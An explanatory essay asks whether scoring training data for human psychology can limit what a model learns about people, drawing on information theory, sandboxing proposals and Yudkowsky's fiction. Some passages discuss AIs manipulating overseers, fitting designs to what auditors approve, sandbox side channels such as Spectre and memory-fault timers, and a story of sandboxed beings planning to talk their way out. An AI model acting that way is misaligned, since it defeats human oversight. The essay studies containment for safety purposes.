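# Can a measure of human psychology in training data limit what an AI model will know about people?

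## What a leakage score measures and why anyone wants one

A large AI model's training data is usually an enormous collection of documents, and most such collections include novels, forum arguments, advice columns, psychology textbooks and a great deal of other writing about people. A model trained on them develops a working internal picture of how people think, feel and act, which researchers call a human model. Some proposals for safer AI would leave out the human model by training a system on science and engineering alone, so that it could design a catalyst or prove a theorem while knowing little about the people who asked for it. To check whether a dataset suits that purpose, the developer would want a leakage score, a number computed from the data that should indicate how much it reveals about human psychology. Researchers disagree about what a low score would guarantee.

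### The case for AI without human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives several reasons for caution about advanced AI that models people. The main one concerns audits. In the paper's example, an AI system designs a mass transit network for a new city, and engineers first test it on made-up city data and find that the designs look good. If the system has no model of human judgement, this is fairly strong evidence that the designs are good, because the system had no means of aiming for what looks good to people. If it does model human judgement, it may have fitted part of the design to what engineers approve of, which makes their approval weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old exam papers and neglects the material, so that as the marks rise they become a worse guide to what the student knows. Removing the human model does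 not completely solve the problem, because engineers who reject flawed designs and rebuild the system until one passes are also selecting for designs that fool them, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker.

They also worry about bugs. The first very capable system may differ from what its builders intended, and some errors would do more harm than others. Their toy example is a system that has an accurate account of human preferences but with the sign flipped. It would work directly against those preferences, which is worse than pursuing some abstract puzzle-solving goal by mistake. They would therefore like the system's knowledge to have low mutual information with human preferences (mutual information is the average number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another). A faulty system with a good psychological model could also manipulate its overseers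 by working out which mistakes they tend to make, which loopholes they will miss and how they will react to what it does. Kumar and Garrabrant add more speculative concerns, for instance that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and they do not present the case as decisive.

The following year, Hubinger (2020) described a similar training plan, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. The developer trains a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspects its internal workings with transparency tools to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else. The hope is that the system will be very good at tasks such as protein folding but much less able to deceive people.

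Proponents of the plan admit several drawbacks. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is hard to define a useful task without referring to what people want. Hubinger points out that STEM AI could not help align later systems with human wishes, since that work involves thinking about humans, so it might speed up technology in general without improving safety. Critics add that people who supervise a model's reasoning step by step give it feedback full of information about themselves, so a developer determined to keep human models out would have to forgo much of that supervision.

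Anyone who accepts these drawbacks still needs to know whether the exclusion has worked. Hubinger's inspection can't begin until there is a model, but a check on the data could come earlier, before the developer has paid for a large training run. The choice of data matters. Kumar and Garrabrant, for example, expect an AI that learns in a computer-generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one that learns from human text and video.

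### Three ways to score a dataset

There appears to be no published standard score for the amount of human psychology in a dataset. The closest work is probably *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025), which tests whether language models have memorised personality questionnaires. The experimenters hide the word "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved" and ask the model to supply it. This tests a finished model, so a developer who wants to score the data itself has to build a score from tools that researchers made for other subjects.

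Consider an invented case: a corpus of one million papers on primate physiology, genetics and physics, of which 2,000, or 0.2%, mention human behaviour.

The easiest score to compute is the share of documents about people. The developer defines what counts as "about people" and has a strong language model label a sample of documents. The developer then trains a small, fast classifier to reproduce those labels, runs it over the whole corpus, and calculates the share of documents it flags. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a dataset from the company Essential AI, includes labels of this sort for 23.6 billion web documents. Its subject codes come from a public-domain analogue of the Dewey library system and include "Philosophy and psychology", which is divided into finer codes. The company used the mathematics code to estimate that mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl, the public web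 archive behind the dataset. The same query with a different code would give a share for psychology. For a scientific corpus, the developer might prefer the approach of *Organize the Web* (2025), which sorts web pages into 24 topics and suggests that its method could label scientific papers by detailed subject area.

The resulting percentage depends a good deal on the tool. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove text bearing on biological weapons from a model's training data. Their simplest filter, which used a keyword list, removed 9.36% of documents from the data for the final phase of training. When they had a classifier review the keyword matches and clear the false alarms, the figure for the same data fell to 4.96%.

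Classifying whole documents can also miss short passages on other subjects. *Essential-Web* gives each document a main subject and at most one secondary subject, so a physiology paper with a single paragraph on how keepers lose patience with a stubborn macaque would very likely count only as physiology. That paragraph could matter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving biology, reports results suggesting that models can learn capabilities from short stretches of text inside otherwise harmless documents. For the primate corpus, a perfect classifier would return 0.2%, and a real one would return a figure close to that.

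A more demanding way to score a corpus is to train a small model on it and test the model on psychological facts. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and gave them all the same multiple-choice test. Guessing earns 25% on this test, and the unfiltered model scored about 50%. Material for a psychological version exists. *BehaviorBench* (2026) draws on the recorded choices of 6,279 people in economic games, answers to a 50-item personality survey, and articles that two journals published in 2025. Psych-201, the dataset used in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), contains trial-by-trial records from 208,021 participants in behavioural experiments.

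Suppose the developer of the primate corpus writes 1,000 yes-or-no questions about how people behave, and the small model gets 540 right. Guessing would get about 500 right, with a standard deviation of 16, so the score of 54% is low but probably not luck. However, a model trained only on physiology and physics may not understand a question about embarrassment, so a low score may reflect its lack of vocabulary as much as its lack of knowledge about people. A few hundred practice questions would teach it the vocabulary, but they would also teach it some psychology.

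An estimate in bits copes better with this because it accounts for what the questions themselves teach the model. If a model gives probability *p* to the correct answer, encoding that answer takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is zero if the model was certain of it and one if the model gave it a probability of one half. *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks* (2020) explains how the bits are counted with an example of two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a model. Alice has a list of answers that Bob lacks. She sends them one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions, so expected answers make shorter messages than surprising ones. After each answer, they both update their copies in the same way. By the end, Bob has all the answers and the same trained model as Alice, and the total length of her messages measures how much she had to tell him.

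Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use this procedure to measure what training has put into a model. Their quantity is

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \; - \; n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here ℓ is the code length of answer *yᵢ* to question *xᵢ*, under the model just before it was trained on that answer. The sum is the total length of Alice's transmission. *L*_test(θ\*) is the average code length per answer when the finished model is tested on new questions of the same kind. Subtracting *n* times this average removes what the finished model still cannot predict and leaves the part that training turned into better prediction. If the answers are random, the result is close to zero, since there was nothing to learn. A developer can compute the result from training logs and a held-out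 test, but it depends on the starting model and training method, so a different learner would give a different number for the same data.

If the developer applied the formula to the whole primate corpus, it would count everything the model learned about chromosomes along with anything it learned about people. A leakage score has to count only psychological answers, and the natural way to get one is to compare a learner trained on the primate corpus with one trained on an equal amount of physics. Alice sends the same 1,000 answers with each learner, and the score is the number of bits by which the primate corpus shortens her transmission. Both learners pick up vocabulary and format from the questions as they go, so much of the difference between the two transmissions that these might have caused cancels out.

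The score can distinguish between cases with the same accuracy. Suppose, for simplicity, that neither learner gains anything from the questions. The physics learner guesses throughout and needs 1,000 bits. If the primate learner knows 80 answers for certain and guesses the other 920, it gets about 540 right and needs 920 bits, for a score of 80. If it instead has 54% confidence on every question, it again gets about 540 right, but its score is only about 5.

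### What the data contains and what follows from it

The phrase "psychology in the data" can mean three different things, and much of the trouble with leakage scores comes from confusing them.

Explicit content means statements about human minds or behaviour that a reader could point to. In the primate corpus, these statements are in the 2,000 papers.

Recoverable information is what the data statistically reveals about people, whether or not any document states it. *Language Models Model Us* shows that GPT-3.5 could accurately infer demographic facts about essay writers from their text alone. Papers about primates can also reveal something about the people who wrote them. If the reported p-values bunch just under 0.05, the customary threshold for a significant result, they carry some information about ambition and the fear of not publishing, even if no paper discusses either. Kumar and Garrabrant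 discuss this difficulty as one of implicit human models. They write that even highly abstract tasks such as puzzles contain information about their designers, especially if the designers tuned the puzzles to encode problems that people care about. Data about a transit network reveals more about people, because the network is designed for them to ride.

Derivable knowledge is what a reasoner could work out about people from general principles and the data together, with enough reasoning. The genetics papers place humans among the apes, and some of the physiology papers might record stress hormones in infant monkeys separated from their mothers. A reasoner that also understands natural selection could conclude that human infants probably suffer when their mothers leave, and that human parents probably form strong attachments to their young. It could reach this conclusion even if no paper in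 the corpus stated it, and without detecting any trace of the authors.

The document share measures only explicit content. Test accuracy and the estimate in bits also measure recoverable information, but only what the small model can extract, and they reflect derivable knowledge only where the small model can derive it. The model the developer eventually trains may be a strong learner that extracts and deduces far more from the same data than the tool that scored it. Deleting the 2,000 papers would reduce the document share to zero but leave the hormones, genomes and p-values in the other 998,000.

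The 0.2% figure describes the explicit content of the papers in the corpus. It takes a further argument to turn that figure into an upper bound on what a model trained on the corpus could derive about people, meaning a guarantee that its knowledge will not exceed some stated amount. People disagree about whether any such argument succeeds, for this score or a better one. Some hold that the data does set an upper bound, because a model must get whatever it knows about people from its data, so a good enough measure of the data limits that knowledge. Others hold that a strong learner can work out things about people that its data doesn't contain, so no score on the data can limit what it will know. A third position accepts a bound only for a stated learner with stated background knowledge, which covers whatever that learner brings to the dataset from other data, its design or its built-in assumptions.

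## The view that data sets an upper bound on knowledge

Suppose there are two possible humanities that differ only in that most people nod to say yes in one and to say no in the other. Both would have written the same million papers on primate physiology, genetics and physics. A model trained only on those papers would receive the same input in either case, so it would form the same belief about nodding, and that belief would be wrong in one of the two cases. A more intelligent model would do no better, because it would have the same papers to reason from. If training involves random numbers, the belief may vary between runs, but the probability of each belief would be the same in both cases.

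This argument holds even if the model can reason without limit. If a clever enough reader could soundly deduce the custom from, say, the hormone measurements, then the humanity with the opposite custom would have produced different measurements, and the two sets of papers would not match. The limit therefore covers what can be deduced from the data as well as what is explicit in it. It applies only to contingent facts, which could have been otherwise. A theorem holds in both humanities, so a model can work it out without the data.

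### The case for a sandbox with controlled data

In December 2022 David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who posts as davidad, applied this reasoning to the design of training runs. His forum post *Side-channels* argues that a developer can prevent a task-specific AI from learning particular facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry by taking two precautions. The first is to train it on error-correcting memory in a sandbox, an isolated program with no access to a clock, a network or any source of randomness. The second is to give the training process only inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus minds made of organosilicon had built the AI and atoms obeyed the Bohr model, the 1913 picture of electrons circling the nucleus in fixed orbits.

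The words "just as likely" matter in this condition because evidence shifts belief from one hypothesis to another only if it is more probable under one of them. If the inputs are equally probable in both universes, seeing them does not change a perfect reasoner's odds. A developer who cared only about psychology could use a narrower version of the condition, in which the data must be equally likely under every psychology that humans might have had.

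Dalrymple's best example of safe data is self-play in Go, where a program learns from games against itself. He also suggests a simulator of Newtonian physics with randomly shaped objects, which would be more useful to engineers and somewhat riskier. The primate corpus fails his test because octopuses would have no reason to write a million papers that include the physiology of apes. It would still fail if the developer deleted the 2,000 papers that mention human behaviour. Most useful engineering data fails too. To design a faster processor, an AI needs to know how existing factories work, which depends on real chemistry and on what people buy. Dalrymple calls this a real trade-off and doesn't think either precaution happens by default. He is arguing against the assumption that a superintelligence could deduce any physical fact by pure logic, which its defenders often illustrate with a few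 video frames of a falling apple.

A post from later the same month, *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, builds on his argument and predicts that an AI has zero probability of learning virology if nobody gave it that data. Whether this is right depends on what counts as virology. Primate genomes contain many remnants of ancient viral infections, so the genetics papers would reveal a good deal about viruses even if none discussed them. Dalrymple's condition would exclude those genomes, but a check for documents about viruses would not.

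Jake Cannell makes a looser argument in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, also from 2022, which proposes testing AI agents in simulated low-technology worlds. He imagines a genius such as von Neumann growing up in a village around 400 BCE. He thinks this person would at best become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and more likely a farmer. Cannell concludes that training data completely constrains what a real agent, with limited computing power, can do. The example is fairly persuasive about technology but much less so about psychology. Plato lived among people and wrote about them at length, and Cannell's simulated agents would also live in societies and learn one another's habits.

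### From the argument to an inequality

Information theory can express the limit as a number of bits. Let *W* stand for a psychological fact, *D* for the dataset and *M* for the trained model. The entropy H(*W*) is the uncertainty about the fact beforehand. A fact with eight equally likely values has an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to settle it. H(*W*|*D*) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for an ideal reader of the dataset. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

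$$I(W;D) = H(W) - H(W\mid D)$$

Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, use an equivalent formula that needs only probabilities:

$$I(W;D) = \sum_{w,d} \Pr(w,d)\,\log_2\frac{\Pr(w,d)}{\Pr(w)\Pr(d)}$$

Suppose *W* is the distance that strangers keep in a queue, sorted into eight equally likely bands, and the dataset shows only whether the band is among the nearer four or the farther four. The reader's uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 2, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The sum gives the same answer. Each band occurs together with its own half with probability 1/8, and the product of their separate probabilities is 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16, so the ratio is 2. Each of the eight terms is 1/8 × log₂ 2, and they add up to 1. In the nodding example, the papers are equally likely under either custom, so every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the mutual information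 is 0.

The next step assumes a chain, *W* → *D* → *M*, in which the world influences the model only through the data. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give a short proof of what follows. In the present notation it runs:

$$I(W;M) = H(W) - H(W\mid M) \;\le\; H(W) - H(W\mid M,D) = H(W) - H(W\mid D) = I(W;D)$$

The inequality in the middle holds because an observer who sees both the model and the data can't be more uncertain about *W*, on average, than one who sees only the model. The equality after it follows from the chain. Once the observer has the data, the model adds no information about *W*, because training only rearranged what was in the data and perhaps mixed in unrelated random numbers. The result, I(*W*;*M*) ≤ I(*W*;*D*), is the data-processing inequality.

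It holds for every learning method and any amount of computing power. A small model and a strong learner have the same upper bound, and the strong learner may come much closer to it. (Usable information and epiplexity, which depend on the learner's computing power, are different quantities.)

### How much one bit allows

A developer would probably want to know how often the model could be right, and Fano's inequality converts bits into a minimum error rate. For a fact with *K* equally likely values, a model that guesses the value is wrong with probability

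$$P_e \ge 1 - \frac{I(W;M) + 1}{\log_2 K}$$

With eight values and 1 bit revealed, the minimum error is 1 − (1 + 1)/3, or one third, so no model can identify the right band more than two thirds of the time, however well it reasons. A sharper form of the bound, given by Scarlett and Cevher, raises the minimum error to about 37%.

The actual error may be much higher. In the queue example, a reader who knows only the half has to guess among four bands and is wrong 75% of the time. A different dataset might also contain 1 bit but point to the correct band about 63% of the time and to one of the other seven at random the rest of the time. A reader who followed it would be wrong only about 37% of the time. The inequality has to hold for both datasets, so the minimum error it gives can't be higher than about 37%.

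The formula above gives a useless negative number for yes-or-no facts, so Scarlett and Cevher supply a version for two values. With 0 bits, the model would be right 50% of the time. With half a bit, it could at best be right 89% of the time, so a score that looks small can allow quite accurate predictions. Suppose the true mutual information between the primate corpus and 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts about people were 80 bits, and yes and no were equally likely for each fact. The model could then get at most about 665 right on average, well above the 540 that the learner with a score of 80 bits got right in the earlier example.

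These calculations all assume that the possible values are equally likely beforehand. If biology alone made one queuing distance 90% likely, a model that understood the biology could be right 90% of the time with 0 bits from the dataset. The data-processing inequality limits how much the data can improve on the prior probabilities, but not how much information those probabilities already contain. The formula also assumes an ideal reasoner who has already worked out every consequence of its assumptions. A real model starts without having done that work, so it may come to know much more about people by thinking.

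### Other routes into the model

In the chain *W* → *D* → *M*, the world influences the model only through the dataset. Scarlett and Cevher cover the more general case in which the world also influences the model through a further input *X*. The bound then becomes I(*W*;*D*,*X*), the information about the world in both inputs together. A real AI model has several such further inputs.

Readers of *Side-channels* suggested the model's architecture and hardware as sources of information. One pointed out that if eight processor cores each add up an eighth of a list, the rounding errors reveal that arrangement, and that each detail of the number format reveals a few more bits about the machine. Dalrymple replied that binary arithmetic is natural enough for aliens to use it too. He expected at least 10% of alien computers to share one disputed feature, a way of storing numbers very close to zero.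 On that estimate, finding the feature would supply at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information about computers rather than people.

Another reader brought up Spectre, a family of processor flaws that let a confined program read memory outside its sandbox. Dalrymple answered that such attacks need a clock or some other source of nondeterminism, which his sandbox removes. The reader doubted that anyone could remove every such source, since the program might be able to build a crude timer out of memory errors.

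Dalrymple cites a rate of 0.2 to 20 memory faults from cosmic rays per billion device-hours and estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 1 to 3 million device-hours. That works out to at most 0.06 expected faults in the whole run. A run a hundred times as long might have six, but a random fault carries no information about human psychology.

The developer's choices seem a more serious problem. A developer might try 1,024 combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the model's size and how fast it learns) and keep the one whose model does best on questions about people. That choice can give the model up to 10 bits of information about people, even if the questions never enter the training data.

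Synthetic data can carry far more information about people. If an older model trained on people's writing wrote some of the training text, information about people can reach the new model through the old one. The inequality still applies to this longer chain, but the developer has to count what the synthetic text contains, and that text may not look like it is about people at all.

Prompts also give a model information about people. A request to design a quiet dishwasher that fits under a counter reveals something about how people live, what annoys them and how tall they are. After release, the model may also receive corrections, further training, search results and long conversations. A bound set by the training data therefore applies to the model at the end of training and no longer holds once people start to use it.

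### Why practical scores measure something else

Even if the developer closed every other route, none of the scores described earlier would equal I(*W*;*D*). Scores that treat documents one at a time can miss information completely. The standard example uses XOR, an operation on two bits that gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Let *W* be a psychological fact that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One document contains *U*, the result of a fair coin toss. A second document contains *V*, which is *W* XOR *U*. There are four equally likely cases:

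| *W* (the fact) | *U* (first document) | *V* (second document) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A reader who has only the first document and sees a 0 can narrow the table to the first row, where *W* is 0, and the third, where *W* is 1. A reader who has only the second document and sees a 0 can narrow it to the first and fourth rows, and *W* could again be 0 or 1. Each document alone provides 0 bits of information about *W*. A reader with both can identify the row and so knows *W*, which means the two documents together provide 1 bit.

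Something like this could easily happen in a scientific archive. Suppose an experiment tests whether people take more risks when someone is watching. To keep the analysts from favouring a result, the experimenters toss a coin to decide whether to call the watched or the unwatched group "group A". One file records the coin toss and another reports whether group A took more risks, so finding the answer requires both files.

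Griffith and Koch call XOR the canonical example of synergistic information, which is present in the whole and absent from every part. Scarlett and Cevher state that adding up the information in separate documents gives an upper bound only if the documents are independent of one another once *W* is known. XOR breaks this condition because, once *W* is known, the first document determines the second. Checking every pair in the primate corpus would mean scoring about 500 billion pairs, and the same construction can spread one bit over three or more documents so that no pair reveals it. Where documents repeat one another, adding up their scores gives a total that is too high.

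Training a small model on the whole corpus at least brings the documents together, but the resulting estimate in bits can be too low or too high. It is the difference between two learners' code lengths, each of which is, on average, at least as large as the true uncertainty. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, point out that such a difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Suppose a perfect reader would need 1,000 bits to encode the answers without the primate corpus and 700 bits with it, so the true information is 300 bits. If the comparison model, trained on physics, needs 1,000 bits and the small model trained on the primate corpus needs 920, the score is 80. If the comparison model is overconfident and needs 1,050 bits, and the primate model needs 700, the score is 350.

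Other methods estimate mutual information directly from samples, and most of them produce lower bounds. McAllester and Stratos propose the difference of code lengths partly because they proved that guaranteed lower bounds are weak. If a lower bound must hold with 99% confidence for any probability distribution, the value computed from *N* samples will almost never exceed 2 ln *N* + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With a million samples, that limit is about 47 bits, even if the true mutual information is thousands of bits.

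A developer also cannot use a lower bound to show that little has leaked. Politis and Pappas (2026) give an example in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*. One popular estimator trains a network to tell genuine pairs of secret and output from shuffled pairs, and the better the network does, the higher the estimate. If the network learns nothing and returns 0 for every pair, the estimate is 0 bits, even if the output is an exact copy of a secret with 256 equally likely values and so leaks all 8 bits.

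*Neural Estimation of Information Leakage for Secure Communication System Design* (2025) describes an estimator of upper bounds on leakage that needs either the true probability of each output given the secret or a neural network's approximation of it. *Feedback Lunch* (2025), which designs codes to keep messages from an eavesdropper, tried the same estimator and often got more than 3 bits of leakage for messages that contained only 3 bits. Such estimates may still be good enough for comparing datasets. *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening* (2026) uses its estimates to rank cases and not as certified amounts, which is sensible because two estimators gave 1.27 and 0.10 for the same case.

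With all of these methods, experimenters can draw a new secret and run the system again, which the developer of a primate corpus cannot do. Mutual information is an average over a joint distribution, which here assigns a probability to each pairing of a possible humanity with a corpus it might have written. One sample would be one humanity and its corpus, and the developer has only one. The problem is much easier when the distribution is known, as in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026). Its secret is drawn at random from a finite list, and its algorithm tracks the correct probability of each item as the output appears. The uncertainty that remains at the end gives the leakage itself, apart from sampling error, whereas a successful attack would give only a lower bound. Nobody has a list of possible human psychologies with the probability of each, or knows what scientific literature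 each one would have produced.

The argument from two humanities shows that a bound exists for contingent facts, but the developer can't use it to calculate that bound for a natural corpus. The only upper bound that is always easy to calculate is the size of the data, since, as Scarlett and Cevher note, *n* binary observations can't provide more than *n* bits of information. If the million papers compress to 15 kilobytes each, they contain at most 120 billion bits about people, which is too high a limit to rule anything out. The size limit is more useful for Go. If everything people wrote for a self-play program, including the rules and the settings, fits in 10 kilobytes, and its random numbers come from a source unrelated to people, then its games contain at most 80,000 bits about humanity, however many it plays.

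## The view that reasoning carries a model past its data

It is easy to keep a self-play Go program ignorant of people, because nothing it needs to learn depends on them. This is harder with a model trained on real science, because people chose the experiments, wrote the papers and built the instruments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that anyone can easily remove one subject from such a model's knowledge and leave the rest intact.

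### The basement and the number 333

*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a hypothetical AI that doesn't model some part of physical or mathematical reality, or models it only in a deliberately limited way. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build such an AI, and he gave two examples of why it would be hard.

Yudkowsky considers an AI that predicts everything else in the world very well but doesn't know what is in a particular basement. Most facts are linked to many others, so the contents of the basement affect things outside it. He expects many simple ways of keeping the AI ignorant to fail because it would build something that isn't technically a model of the basement but plays the same role.

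Suppose a house uses 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, or 11 if there is a freezer in the basement. An AI that has to predict daily use without modelling the basement might start by guessing 10.5 for every house and be wrong by half a kilowatt-hour each time. Training favours any change that reduces this error, so the AI will probably acquire an internal quantity that is 1 for houses with a freezer and 0 for houses without one. Its developers might label this quantity "unexplained load". The AI then knows everything about the freezer that affects its predictions, but a developer who searched it for a model of the basement might find nothing.

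A model trained on the primate corpus could learn about people in the same way. If it has to predict the papers' p-values, it will predict them more accurately with an internal quantity that is high when the authors stood to gain or lose a lot from the result. That quantity would be a small part of a model of people, even if no document about psychology contributed to it.

Yudkowsky's other example is a very good mathematician that must never know whether 333 is prime. It might have to ignore casting out nines whenever it saw 333 in decimal form. This old arithmetic check relies on the fact that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so 333 is divisible by 9 and is not prime. Yudkowsky then wonders what would happen if someone asked the mathematician to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1). The answer is 333, so the question already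 contains a factorisation. To stay ignorant, the mathematician would have to get some calculations wrong or refuse to do them.

Exclusion fails for different reasons in these two cases. The AI learns about the freezer from the meter readings, which are data about another subject. If the developer had removed those readings and everything else that depends on the basement, the AI could not have learned of the freezer by reasoning, so the example is compatible with the data-processing inequality. The mathematician needs no data about 333, and no choice of training documents could keep the fact from it while leaving it able to do arithmetic.

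### The behaviorist genie

Epistemic exclusion matters most for a design described in *Behaviorist genie*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "genie" to mean an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. The builders of a behaviorist genie have stopped it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows.

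Such an AI might still understand materials and technology extremely well. It would have trouble manipulating its programmers, and it would be less able to improve itself, since that requires a model of its own mind. It would also be less likely to create simulated people who can suffer, a danger that Yudkowsky calls mindcrime. Arbital presents the genie as one of the few known restrictions that might make an AI safer to build while leaving it able to do something very important. A serious drawback is that the genie, like Hubinger's STEM AI, couldn't help much with working out what people value.

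There are two broad ways to build one. In the first, a cleanly designed AI could detect when a modelling problem had become a problem about minds and pass it to the approved models. It would have to reliably recognise whenever it was modelling a human, including when it was modelling something humans had partly affected. The freezer example suggests this is hard, because nothing about "unexplained load" indicates a basement. An AI that could modify itself would also need a goal of keeping the restriction, or it might treat the gap as a source of errors and repair it.

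The builders could instead use a known algorithm that doesn't improve itself, and have human monitors approve each new subject it models. According to Arbital, this would take a great deal of vigilance if the AI tried to open a new area of human modelling every second. At that rate, the monitors would make 86,400 checks a day. Filtering the training data instead of using monitors takes much less work, because the builders withhold a subject only once, before training. But filtering does nothing afterwards to stop the model from working out that subject from what it learned about others.

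A commenter on the page finds the design improbable because people would have to accept a massive loss of effectiveness for safety. The commenter also finds it hard to imagine an AI that is more or less under control until it starts thinking about people, and suspects that such an AI would be deeply flawed in a way that would cause other trouble too. This is a good reason not to rely on the exclusion alone. It has less force against Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits, which concerns how much engineers can conclude from their own approval of a design, a question that arises even if nothing is wrong with the AI.

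### Seven grids of starlight

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) illustrates how far a reasoner could get from very little data, which the basement example doesn't show. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by present standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to change brightness, one every second, each becoming brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. The stars are at very different distances, but only at Earth do the changes arrive at regular intervals. People record the sequence of bright and dim as bits.

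The bits fall into groups of 32, and neighbouring groups differ in only a few places. The sequence begins to repeat approximately after 16,384 bits, or 512 groups, so it seems to be a grid 512 groups wide. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when the grid has 256 rows and the total is 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits. Groups side by side resemble each other more than groups one above the other, which is evidence against an ordinary flat picture.

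After years of work, scientists have two leading theories. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change step by step under a fixed rule. To guard against theories that merely fit known data, the scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

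Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits are enough to show that the objects in the five-dimensional space have moved slightly, which none of the leading automaton theories predicted. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, and the scientists have to make major revisions to their theories. The fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as they expect. They have now worked out a good part of the physics of another universe from seven still images.

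The images are frames of video from aliens who are probably running humanity's universe on a computer, which puts the humans in the position of an AI in a sandbox. Over the following millennia, the frames show creatures with tentacles trying to teach the humans to say "rock". The humans conclude that the aliens aren't very bright. Evolutionary psychologists work out how such creatures might have evolved, guess at their psychology and plan how to persuade them to let humanity out.

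This last step is the closest to the question of modeling people, and it depends on more than physics, because the psychologists start only after watching the aliens behave. A model trained on physics papers would have no comparable observations of people until someone prompted it, apart from whatever the papers revealed about their authors.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He accepts that there is a limit to what can be inferred from data, and his account of it agrees with information theory. On average, one more bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A redundant message contains no more information than its compressed version, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity gives no information about it. He complains that people hear that the limit is finite and assume it must be small.

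A rough calculation shows what he means. Suppose someone could write the laws of a universe in 8,000 bits. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight, would initially give those laws a probability of around 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰. If each bit of evidence eliminated half of the remaining probability, about 8,000 bits would single them out, and the first grid has more than 500 times as many. The margin would be smaller for a real message, which is redundant, and no physical computer could go through all the hypotheses. Still, the theoretical limit on what can be inferred from the data is far above what human scientists achieve.

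Yudkowsky applies this to a webcam in the story's best-known claim. He writes that an ideal reasoner would have invented general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, although it might rank the theory below Newtonian mechanics. He adds that it might even guess the theory from the first frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends. It takes at least three frames to show acceleration, because two positions give one velocity and a third gives another to compare it with. At 30 frames a second, the apple falls about 1.1 centimetres farther in the second interval than in the first.

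### Two apples and a breeze

Dalrymple had this claim in mind when he objected to the falling apple example. In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed reply to the claim.

According to the reply, the first few frames would indeed teach a superintelligence a lot. Two images of an apple that has turned slightly might be enough to infer a solid, three-dimensional object, and a third image adds information about changes in speed. But frame 21 adds very little to the first 20.

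Gravity is much harder to infer, because Newton's theory holds that all masses attract one another. By titotal's figures, two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times as much. A webcam would show the two apples falling at the same rate without moving towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's theory to an observer who knows nothing about the Earth.

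More video wouldn't solve the problem. Averaging over many recordings cancels random errors, but two apples close together may alter the flow of air so that it pushes them slightly towards each other every time. An observer who doesn't know what wind is can't separate that push from gravity. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in a laboratory, he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a sensitive torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out air currents. A video wouldn't capture such an experiment by accident. titotal concludes more generally that observations can support a theory only if they isolate the variable the theory is about.

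The apple's acceleration has many other explanations. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground could exert a constant force on everything, or objects could simply accelerate whenever nothing stops them. Newton's explanation needs an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times farther away than anything in view. A reasoner who prefers simple explanations has little reason to favour it. The evidence that favours general relativity over Newton is even harder to observe with a webcam. One test measured how far the Sun bends passing starlight. The angle is 1.75 arcseconds, or about a two-thousandth of a degree, and astronomers had to wait for an eclipse to photograph the effect.

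Near the end of the reply, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with code that contains neither theory of gravity. The files would look the same whichever theory described the real world, so nobody could deduce the right theory from what they show. This is the same argument as the one from two humanities, applied to pictures instead of papers.

### Having a hypothesis and having grounds for it

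titotal reads the passage as a claim about belief, on which the superintelligence would assign Newton's theory a high probability after three frames and general relativity a decent one after a single frame and some grass. The reply acknowledges a weaker reading, on which the superintelligence would merely come up with the equations, as mathematicians come up with geometries that have no known use. It sets that reading aside because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations.

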